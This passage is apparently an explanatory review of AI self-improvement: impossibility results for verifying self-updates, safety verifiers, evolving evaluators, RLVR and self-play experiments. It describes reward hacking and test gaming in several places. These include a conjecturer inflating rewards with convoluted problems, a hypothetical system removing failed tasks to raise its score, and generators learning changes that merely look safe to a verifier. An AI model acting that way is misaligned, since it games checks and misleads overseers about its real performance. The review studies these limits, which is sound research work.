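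Another option is to change the rules of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three assumptions about an agent that can reason about its own beliefs: it believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes that it believes them, and it believes whatever its logic proves. Most formal models of rational agents in philosophy, game theory and computer science rely on logics that face this obstacle. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid it, but agents that use them lose some of the reasoning that the usual models take for granted.

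In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu study estimates based on heuristic arguments that fall short of proof. If an estimator learns that there is a good argument that some quantity is large, it could raise its estimate without seeing the argument, which is a kind of trust in its own reasoning. They think Löb's theorem probably doesn't rule this out. But a later argument can overturn any such estimate, so a library of estimates would need a way to withdraw entries and whatever depends on them.

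The simplest solution is to avoid having to trust successors. In the Fermat project, every agent's proofs had to pass the same Lean kernel, so people could have replaced the agents with different ones without proving anything about them. An agent that acts in the world could similarly require its successors to keep a fixed checker and act only on proofs that it accepts. No generation could then improve the checker or its axioms, and each would have to take the axioms on faith, as the builders did. This still leaves a lot of room for improvement, because almost everything that makes a prover good lies outside the kernel. The Löbian obstacle is more serious for a system that has to justify changes to its own foundations.

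### Why no automatic test gets every update right

Moser and colleagues prove that, even if we drop the requirement of proof, no program that takes the current version and a proposed one and always answers yes or no can be both sound and complete for all possible updates.

The proof constructs an update that the test gets wrong. Let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let the current version score 0. The proposed new version runs the test on itself. If the test accepts it, the new version outputs 0, so the test has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If the test rejects it, the new version outputs 1, so the test has rejected a real improvement. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

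Several weaker requirements fail for similar reasons. Even if a search only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one, someone can build a list on which it fails. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a deterministic program could try every sequence of coin tosses and take the majority verdict. Hiding the test's code makes a bad update harder to construct, but the update still exists. The theorems do not apply to a test that consults a person.

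They also don't rule out self-improvement. The theorem forbids only a test that is both sound and complete, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Completeness matters less than soundness in a long loop, as the NOVA model showed for verifiers that reject most good results. A sound test could reject many updates and still let a system go far beyond its builders. The theorem doesn't estimate how many good updates such a test would have to reject.

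In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He argues that adding a supervisor doesn't solve this, because an AI able to audit a general AI would also be general and would need its own supervisor. He concludes that automatic certification can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

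The conclusion is too strong for systems that can't change every part of themselves. If every payment an AI makes must pass through a fixed program that blocks amounts above $100, the limit survives any change to the rest of the system. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such shields sacrifice generality, but the loss may be small, and the program can be far less capable than the AI.

### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

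Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the test. Suppose the test runs the current version and a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps each, and accepts a candidate that scores higher than the current version within that time. It then never accepts a candidate that scores lower within T steps, and it finds a higher-scoring candidate if there is one. The update from the impossibility proof is no longer a counterexample, because it would have to run the whole test before answering, which takes more than T steps.

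However, the guarantee covers only the bounded score. Suppose a test has six tasks and counts an answer only if it arrives before the time limit, while the true score counts every correct answer, however late. The original version solves all six tasks but always misses the limit. Each update then makes one answer fast enough to count and another wrong.

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
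|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three updates pass the test and genuinely meet its standard, and none is designed to fool it. Yet the final version can solve only half the tasks that the original could.

With a longer time limit, the test would have given a score of 6 to the original version and 5 to the first update, and rejected the update. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the evaluation with a larger budget from time to time. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the generator adapted to the schedule of these checks. They built the example to prove that such a decline is possible, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The example also assumes that late answers are valuable. They wouldn't be in a system that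 controls a car's brakes, so the measured score would be the better one there.

### Rare errors over many updates

Most tests of new AI systems are statistical and have some error rate. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether such a test can accept safe changes indefinitely while keeping the total number of unsafe changes it accepts within a limit.

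Suppose a classifier gives each proposed change a score. The scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages are Δ standard deviations apart. If the false-acceptance rate is δ, the classifier can accept at most a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

of the safe changes, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. Let Δ be 1, and allow one expected false acceptance in total, counting as if every proposal were unsafe. Over 100 updates, δ is 1%, and the classifier can accept about 9% of safe changes. Over a million updates, δ is one in a million, and the share falls to about 0.009%.

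If every proposal were safe, this classifier would accept at most about 9 changes in 100 updates, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. A sound verifier that accepted half of the proposals would accept 500,000 in a million. Scrivens also proves that if the false-acceptance rate falls as a power of the number of updates, fast enough to keep the total risk finite, the classifier accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average, however long the process runs. This result does not hold for some slower schedules, but the limits for a given number of updates still apply to them.

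The sound verifier in the paper measures how far a new version's parameters are from the current version's. Suppose the current version could get worse by m on some measure and still be safe, and that moving its parameters a distance d can worsen that measure by at most L × d. Then every version within a distance of m/L from the current one is safe, and the verifier accepts only those.

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, after adding 147,456 trainable ones. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes tested within the chosen distance were safe, and the verifier accepted 35% of safe changes. With only 50 tests, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of such changes are unsafe. The claim of zero false acceptances depends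 on L, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by five as a precaution. A deliberately chosen change could be much more harmful than a random one. Of 100 random changes outside the distance, only 8 were unsafe. For smaller systems, with up to 17,408 parameters, a mathematical bound on L replaces the estimate.

The comparison over a million updates makes verifiers look better than they are. "Safe" here means that the model has not become much worse, so the totals don't count improvements. The region the verifier can certify is also small. In calculations for four model sizes, training left it within 2 to 12 steps. To go further, the system would have to verify a new starting point, and the total of 500,000 doesn't account for the work of doing this repeatedly.

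The classifier's limit also depends heavily on how well it separates the two groups. With a separation of three standard deviations instead of one, the formula allows about 40,000 safe changes in a million updates. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical systems, which would put the limit at about two. The main theorem assumes that the two distributions stay the same, but a generator that learned to produce changes that look safe would probably reduce the separation further.

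The theorem makes a more basic assumption, that safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere in whatever the classifier measures. The distance check also accepts or rejects changes, and it works because no unsafe changes lie close to the starting point. A classifier that took this distance as an input could use the same rule. The theorem is therefore better understood as a limit on tests whose measurements never cleanly separate safe changes from unsafe ones. Its practical advice to look for a region where errors are impossible, even a small one, is still sound for a long series of updates.

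### Letting the evaluator evolve

A fixed test is limited because systems eventually pass nearly all of its tasks, and some kinds of work, such as writing a scientific paper, have no objective test. A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. This protects the original goal, including any mistake the builders made in writing it down.

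*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) allows more change. The system is named after the hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. It builds on *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues), which found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel method chooses which agent to modify next by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 48 of 100, while agent B passes 10 of 20 and its descendants pass 65 of 100. A has the better score, but the pooled rates are 50% for A's family and 62.5% for B's, so the search would favour B.

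In the Red Queen system, each version contains agents that do tasks and evaluators that judge their work, and a language model edits both. The search runs in epochs. Within an epoch, a frozen evaluator judges all the agents that depend on it, so the standard stays the same. Meanwhile, possible replacements for the evaluator judge a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the epoch, the best of them replaces the current evaluator if it does better on these examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, to avoid comparing agents under different standards.

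To reduce the influence of luck, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy, taking the fifth percentile of the plausible values. Suppose one evaluator has judged 8 of 10 examples correctly and another 70 of 100. The first has the higher raw score, but its cautious estimate is about 53% and the second's is about 62%, so the system ranks the second higher.

Iacob and colleagues compared this method with a version of the Huxley-Gödel search that keeps its evaluators fixed:

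| Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering tasks solved (DeepSWE) | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Coding exercises solved (Polyglot) | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Generated papers accepted by automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Mean score for olympiad proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

These results come from one search per method in each domain, so chance could explain some of the differences. When the two searches had used equal resources, their provers had the same mean score, and the advantage appeared only later in the search. The evolving system also produced one of the three graders of the proofs. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 of a pipeline that people had designed. It earned full marks on 48% of gradings, compared with 55% for that pipeline. Automated judges scored all the papers and proofs.

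The software engineering result doesn't depend on such judges, because it counts the tasks on which the agent's code passed the benchmark's tests. However, the evolving evaluator may not have produced that result. The system changed its code reviewer 11 times, and every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The best coding agent appeared after only three of the changes. More likely, learning to review code improved software that the coding agent also used, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected shared software or both roles.

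The last reviewer was more accurate than the earlier ones. On patches that both it and earlier reviewers had judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85%. It also accepted fewer of the patches that passed, 47% compared with their 89%. Averaged over the two groups, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Evolution also corrected a bias in paper reviewing. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and 32% of a set of human-written papers. But equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups are equally good. The reward treats every AI-written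 paper in the collection as bad, so it would also teach a reviewer to reject good ones.

The labelled examples limit how much the evaluators can improve, as Iacob and colleagues point out. If the system compares evaluators exactly on N equally weighted examples, each new evaluator has to get at least one more right than the last, so there can be at most N replacements. If the labels are human grades, as in *SoundnessBench*, an evaluator with better judgment than the graders is marked wrong where it correctly disagrees with them. The agents can still surpass the graders at producing work whose quality the graders can recognise. For work whose quality the graders can't recognise, the labels give no reason to prefer one evaluator to another.

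### Keeping the standard out of the system's reach

The Red Queen system's evaluators can change, but its labelled examples and scoring software cannot. Tan and colleagues set a similar limit in MetaRSI, which may rewrite its training data, its weights and the software around the model, but not its sealed evaluator.

A system that can edit the standard it is judged by can raise its score without getting better, which is the case for sealing the evaluator. The choice of tasks needs the same protection. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 tasks and may remove any it considers unsuitable. If it removes 30 of the tasks it fails, its score rises to 86%. Each removal might look reasonable, because many real tasks are ambiguous or out of date.

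Even if a system can't edit its tests, they become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose 100 versions are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks. The best of them will score about 62% by luck. If a system keeps selecting versions on the same tasks, some of this luck will accumulate in its scores and look like progress. Iacob and colleagues guard against this with three sets of tasks. The model that edits the code sees results only from the first set, the search selects versions on the second, and the third provides the final scores. The third set stays reliable only while nobody uses it to choose between versions, so a loop that runs for years needs new tasks.

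New tasks don't require a new standard. In formal mathematics, the system could propose new statements indefinitely while the kernel's rules stayed the same. Iacob and colleagues tested a change of tasks with agents that design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, and the researchers gradually put larger obstacles in its path. The final test was jumping, which the search had never used. With the changing obstacles, all five searches produced a design that taught the robot to jump, and the average score was 0.365. When the task stayed the same, three of five did, and the average was 0.306. People chose both the obstacle schedule and the final test.

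Where people have to label the answers, new tasks become more expensive as the system improves, because fewer people can write a problem that it fails and also grade its answer. A sealed test also preserves its builders' mistakes, such as a time limit that excludes valuable answers. People could let the system propose changes to the test, as long as they decide whether to adopt them. They could start by running older versions of the system on the proposed test. In the six-task example, a longer time limit would reverse the ranking of all four versions. This would show that the two tests conflict, and people would then have to decide whether late answers are worth having.

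## Experiments in training models on their own checked outputs

Many self-improving systems train a model on its own attempts that pass a fixed test. Many experiments have shown that such a system can outdo the model it started from. The evidence that it can outdo a model trained on human examples, or its builders, is strongest in games and formal mathematics.

### Go without human games

The original AlphaGo learned from games between human experts before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, began with only the rules and a neural network that chose moves at random. In each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these guesses to explore continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and the rules determine the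 winner. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winner, so the next search starts from better guesses.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which had been trained on human games, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). It also played better than everyone who built it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi. The new program, AlphaZero, reached a superhuman level in both games and in Go within 24 hours. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so skill at one game did not carry over to the others.

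Go suits this method unusually well, because the program always has an equally strong opponent and the score is never wrong. Training a language model in mathematics or medicine requires a supply of problems and a way to check the answers. Much of the later research is about where to get both.

### Keeping the reasoning that worked

*STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, applied the idea to reasoning in ordinary language. The method needs only questions with known answers and a few worked examples that show the model how to reason step by step. The model attempts all the questions, and the method keeps the reasoning that led to right answers. When the model gets a question wrong, it is given the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The method then trains the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeats the process.

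With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. A version of GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger and trained to give the answers directly, reached 73.0%.

The filter checks only the final answer, so when a model guesses on yes-or-no questions, half of its worthless reasoning will pass. STaR also needs a model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that the method also often makes the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

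### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also learns from failures. It became the main way to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. One step of a common version, called GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.
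3. Each solution gets an advantage, A = (r − r̄)/σ, where r is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation.
4. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems the model could learn most from are the ones most likely to give it no signal. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a right solution.

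### Whether it adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test.

Training can raise a model's pass@k for small k and lower it for large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and before training the model solves each of them 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

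Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but worse with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

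Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to some of the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Six versions of RLVR gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

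Pass@k at large k matters more for a system that accumulates results than for most users. If the verifier is sound, one success in 256 attempts is enough to add a result to the library. Training that raises reliability but loses rare solutions could therefore slow progress on the hardest problems.

However, making a model more reliable can also expand what it can do. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it will complete the proof about 12% of the time. This would appear as a new ability on a test of whole proofs, but only as an increase in reliability on a test of single steps.

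The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can move the weights. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small trained model solved 29 school problems that the base model had got wrong when it gave its most likely answer, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mainly improved the format of the answers, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a harder test of 30 problems. The base model solved 20 within 64 attempts, and the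 trained model solved 19, including none of the 10 that the base model had failed. The developers cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, although they had not tried ProRL's method.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling average can hide new abilities. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes through a set of mathematical problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, almost two thirds of training went into problems that the model already solved at least seven times out of eight. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

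Some of those gains may be luck. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts. It then has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even if the model has not changed. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed eight times, and found that the model eventually solved about 65% of them during training. Luck is an even bigger concern here, because eight failures are weak evidence that a problem was out of reach.

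A second experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues is more convincing. They trained only on problems where the model had failed all eight attempts. There were no successes to reinforce, so the training could only make the failed attempts less likely, but it still raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the losses to rare correct solutions that disappear before training has sampled them often enough to reinforce them. Anchoring the model to its original behaviour on the problems at risk improved both its single-attempt accuracy and its coverage across many attempts.

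Variety in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the number of samples. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) studied programming problems that a model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Ordinary self-training on correct solutions barely helped, even with 16 times as many samples. Training the model on its attempts at deliberately different strategies more than tripled its pass@8 on new problems. Varied but incorrect solutions even worked better as training data than ordinary correct ones, so filtering for correctness was not the main source of the gain.

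Cai and colleagues reported the largest increase in pass@k at high k, but they used worked solutions from an outside teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained it briefly on the teacher's solutions, and then applied RLVR. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

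Yue and colleagues are probably right that standard RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but this seems to depend on how people choose the problems and samples. The experiments mostly used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger systems that proved open problems in 2026.

### AlphaProof and self-play in mathematics

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. People had written too few problems in Lean to train it, so DeepMind automatically translated problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. A mistranslation does less harm than a mistake in an answer key would, because it still produces a precise statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove, and Lean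 prevents an invalid proof from earning a reward.

For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and trains on them before trying the original again. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) described as silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. Researchers have since applied provers to open conjectures.

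AlphaProof used a fixed language model to write the variants. A fixed model may run out of new problems to suggest if the system runs for longer, so other researchers also train the model that writes the problems. In STP, a 2025 system by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, a conjecturer proposes statements just beyond the prover's ability, as *Bourbaki* (2025) explains. The prover attempts these statements and the original training problems.

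Useful conjectures are harder to produce than valid Lean code. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 Mathlib files, but only 3,776 were both well formed and too hard for a standard automatic tactic. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats two theorems as neighbours if any prover would do about equally well on both. In this framework, a conjecturer that moves between neighbours can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially if the network of theorems is well enough connected. Nobody knows whether the theorems mathematicians care about are that well connected, and a trivial variation adds as much to the number of proved theorems as a major result does.

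Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran such a loop for about 200 rounds, targeting 3,323 formal problems from school to undergraduate level. In each round, a conjecturer wrote a simpler problem related to each unsolved target. A solver with 7 billion parameters then made eight attempts at every problem, Lean checked them, and the solver trained on the correct proofs of problems it had solved at most half the time. The conjecturer received a higher reward for problems with a low but nonzero solve rate. A third model, the guide, scored each new problem for relevance and clarity.

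After 6.3 million attempts, the small solver had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per problem. This comparison favours the small solver, which made more than 400 times as many attempts and trained on the targets. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. Self-play eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that this method never solved, or about one every two rounds.

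The gains slowed as the run continued. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved and estimated that it would level off at 67.1%, about 7 percentage points above ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of the remaining targets may be false, because the language model that screened them for translation errors could have missed some. The estimate also assumes a fixed method and model size, so a better conjecturer could raise it.

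Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to earn rewards with problems that did not help the solver prove the targets. Its problems grew long and convoluted, and more than 80% came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C". The solver had more solvable problems to train on, but proved fewer of the targets. Lean could not prevent this, because the proofs were correct. When Bailey and colleagues left the conjecturer untrained, as in AlphaProof, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the conjecturer could write. The guide's judgment came partly from people, since the researchers had refined its instructions by reading generated problems and noting their flaws.

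### Models that set their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the target problems as well. A single model proposes programming tasks and solves them, starting from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Hiding one of these three parts creates a task, such as predicting the output or finding an input that would produce it. The model is rewarded for proposing a task only if it solves the task on some attempts but not all, and the reward is higher the less often it succeeds.

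Running a program is easy even when predicting its behaviour is hard, so every working program provides a prediction problem whose correct answer nobody had to write.

This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematical tests. Models trained on human coding tasks gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Its overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human tasks.

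That result depended on the starting model. The same method reached about 46.8 when it started from the general version of Qwen, while a rival trained from that version on 57,000 problems supplied by people reached 48.6. Qwen code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 and finished at 19.2, below the 35.0 that the smallest Qwen code model had scored before self-play. "Zero data" therefore describes only the last stage of training. The pretrained model had already learned programming and mathematics from human text, and what it had learned largely determined how much self-play could add.

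R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), uses no program to check answers. It trains a challenger and a solver in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. The solver's most common answer to each question becomes the label, as *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes. If p is the share of answers that agree with the label, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The reward is 1 when half of the solver's answers match the label and 0.2 when 90% do. The method therefore favours questions on which half of the answers contradict the label, and on those questions the label is likely to be wrong.

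Huang and colleagues still reported gains of 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning for a 4-billion-parameter model. But over three rounds, the share of labels that matched a stronger model's answers fell from 79% to 63%. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that in loops of this kind, the variety of proposed questions also stops growing early, at about the point where the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity fail to detect this.

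### Collapse and scientific amnesia

Even with correct verdicts and a fixed set of tasks, a model can lose its gains. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming using REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO. The model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. According to Lin, it fell because training narrowed the model around a few rewarded patterns until it lost its broader ability to write code. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier weights did not prevent the fall.

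That was a single run, but shorter ones showed the same pattern. Lin linked ten campaigns of 20 steps, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Pass@1 at the end of the chain averaged 11.8% with the basic method and 20.7% with GRPO. Carrying forward the best version from each campaign, and stopping the next one soon after its expected peak, gave 22.2%. With both training methods, the model lost about 17 points between its peak and the end of a typical campaign. Improvements on the training tasks did not carry over to harder problems or problems in other languages.

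Developers can avoid the worst of this by saving the model at its peak, but they still need new gains to build on the old ones, and these chains show little sign of that. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall, a form of model collapse, over ten generations of training on unfiltered output. Only filtering by task performance sustained the early gain.

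A system can also train a model repeatedly without learning to train it better. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, call this scientific amnesia. Each training campaign may improve the model, but the system keeps repeating bad choices of settings or rediscovering good ones. They compared five ways of choosing the settings for three successive campaigns, including one that reused what had worked before and one in which a language model reasoned about past results. Between the first campaign and the third, peak performance fell for four of the five and rose from 56% to 69% for the other, a simple fixed schedule.

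These declines were only 6 to 12 percentage points, each from a single run. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment up to three times per method, reusing past settings had the best average, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. The experiment's question, whether one campaign makes the next easier, is more useful than its results. Improvement can compound only if it does, and a rising score within one campaign does not show this.

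### Training the verifier too

When the generator stops improving, better feedback can sometimes help it improve again. A model often approves its own flawed solutions, but it finds the flaws more easily when it can compare them with a correct solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this advantage to train a verifier. One copy of a model writes criticism with access to the reference solution, and another copy learns to produce the same criticism without that access.

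The test used mathematical problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts. After up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision, the model solved 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. A trained verifier half the generator's size was almost as good as the full-sized one, at 26.4%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of Qwen3-8B, solved 17.8% without a verifier. On the hardest set of science questions, a verifier trained in the same way raised the success rate from 1.5% to 21%.

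Wu and Raghunathan then took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR and trained it further with the verifier's criticism available between attempts. Its success rate on the first attempt, before any criticism, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR produced no gain.

Most of this improvement didn't depend on the reference solutions. On the two sets of problems combined, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator criticised itself. The trained verifier's advantage grew to about 4 points after 20 rounds of revision. Known answers still determined the reward in both cases, so bad advice from the verifier couldn't cause a wrong answer to count as right. Better generators might provide harder examples for training better verifiers, but Wu and Raghunathan ran only one round of generator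 training, so they did not test whether this cycle would continue.

### How far the gains carry

The experiments differ greatly in how long they ran and in what they tested afterwards.

| Design | Amount of repetition | Where people tested the skill |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Continuous self-play over days | Go; AlphaZero learned each game separately |
| STaR | Several rounds | New questions of the same kinds |
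| Standard RLVR | One run of many steps | New problems with known answers |
| RLVR with teacher guidance | Three rounds | New mathematical problems |
| AlphaProof | One long run, plus extra training on hard problems | New formal problems |
| Self-play with a guide | About 200 rounds | The target problems themselves |
| Absolute Zero | More than 200 training steps | Human-written coding and mathematical problems |
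| R-Zero | Three rounds | Mathematics and general reasoning questions |
| Repeated coding campaigns | Ten campaigns | Harder and non-English problems, without gains |
| Training with a learned verifier | One round for the generator | New mathematical problems |

Many of these designs show improvement over several rounds, but none shows acceleration, in which earlier rounds make later ones faster or more productive. In the longest language-model run, Bailey and colleagues' self-play, progress slowed, but the targets also became harder as the solver used up the easy ones.

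Absolute Zero provides some of the best evidence of transfer, because a model that practised on programs became better at mathematics. But mathematical answers are also easy to check, and the pretrained model already knew a lot of mathematics. None of these tests measured whether the training improves judgments that lack an agreed check, such as which research problem to pursue.

Self-play is also harder to run on such tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) notes that loops without training data often do poorly on open-ended factual questions, and gives its model a search engine to supply outside information. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that in mathematics, the solver's success rate shows whether a problem is at the right level of difficulty. Without a reliable check, that rate can't be measured, so the proposer may alternate between trivial and impossible tasks, or keep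 returning to familiar ones.

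## AI systems that do the research behind their successors

In the experiments on training, people wrote the training code, chose the method and decided when to stop. AI systems have begun to do some of this work. If they did it better than their builders, each generation could speed up work on the next, as Good expected. The evidence comes partly from published experiments on tools, agents and training runs, and partly from AI companies, which decide how much of their evidence outsiders can see.

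### AlphaEvolve and its evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves a program by editing it many times and keeping the versions that score well. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be quite crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. The system then repeats four steps, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection:

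1. It samples some of the better programs from its population.
2. A language model writes modified versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
4. Correct programs that rank highly join the population, and the system drops the others.

If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest-scoring programs, its population could soon consist of near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, explains that AlphaEvolve also preserves variety, for instance by evolving separate groups of programs or by considering a program's length and complexity.

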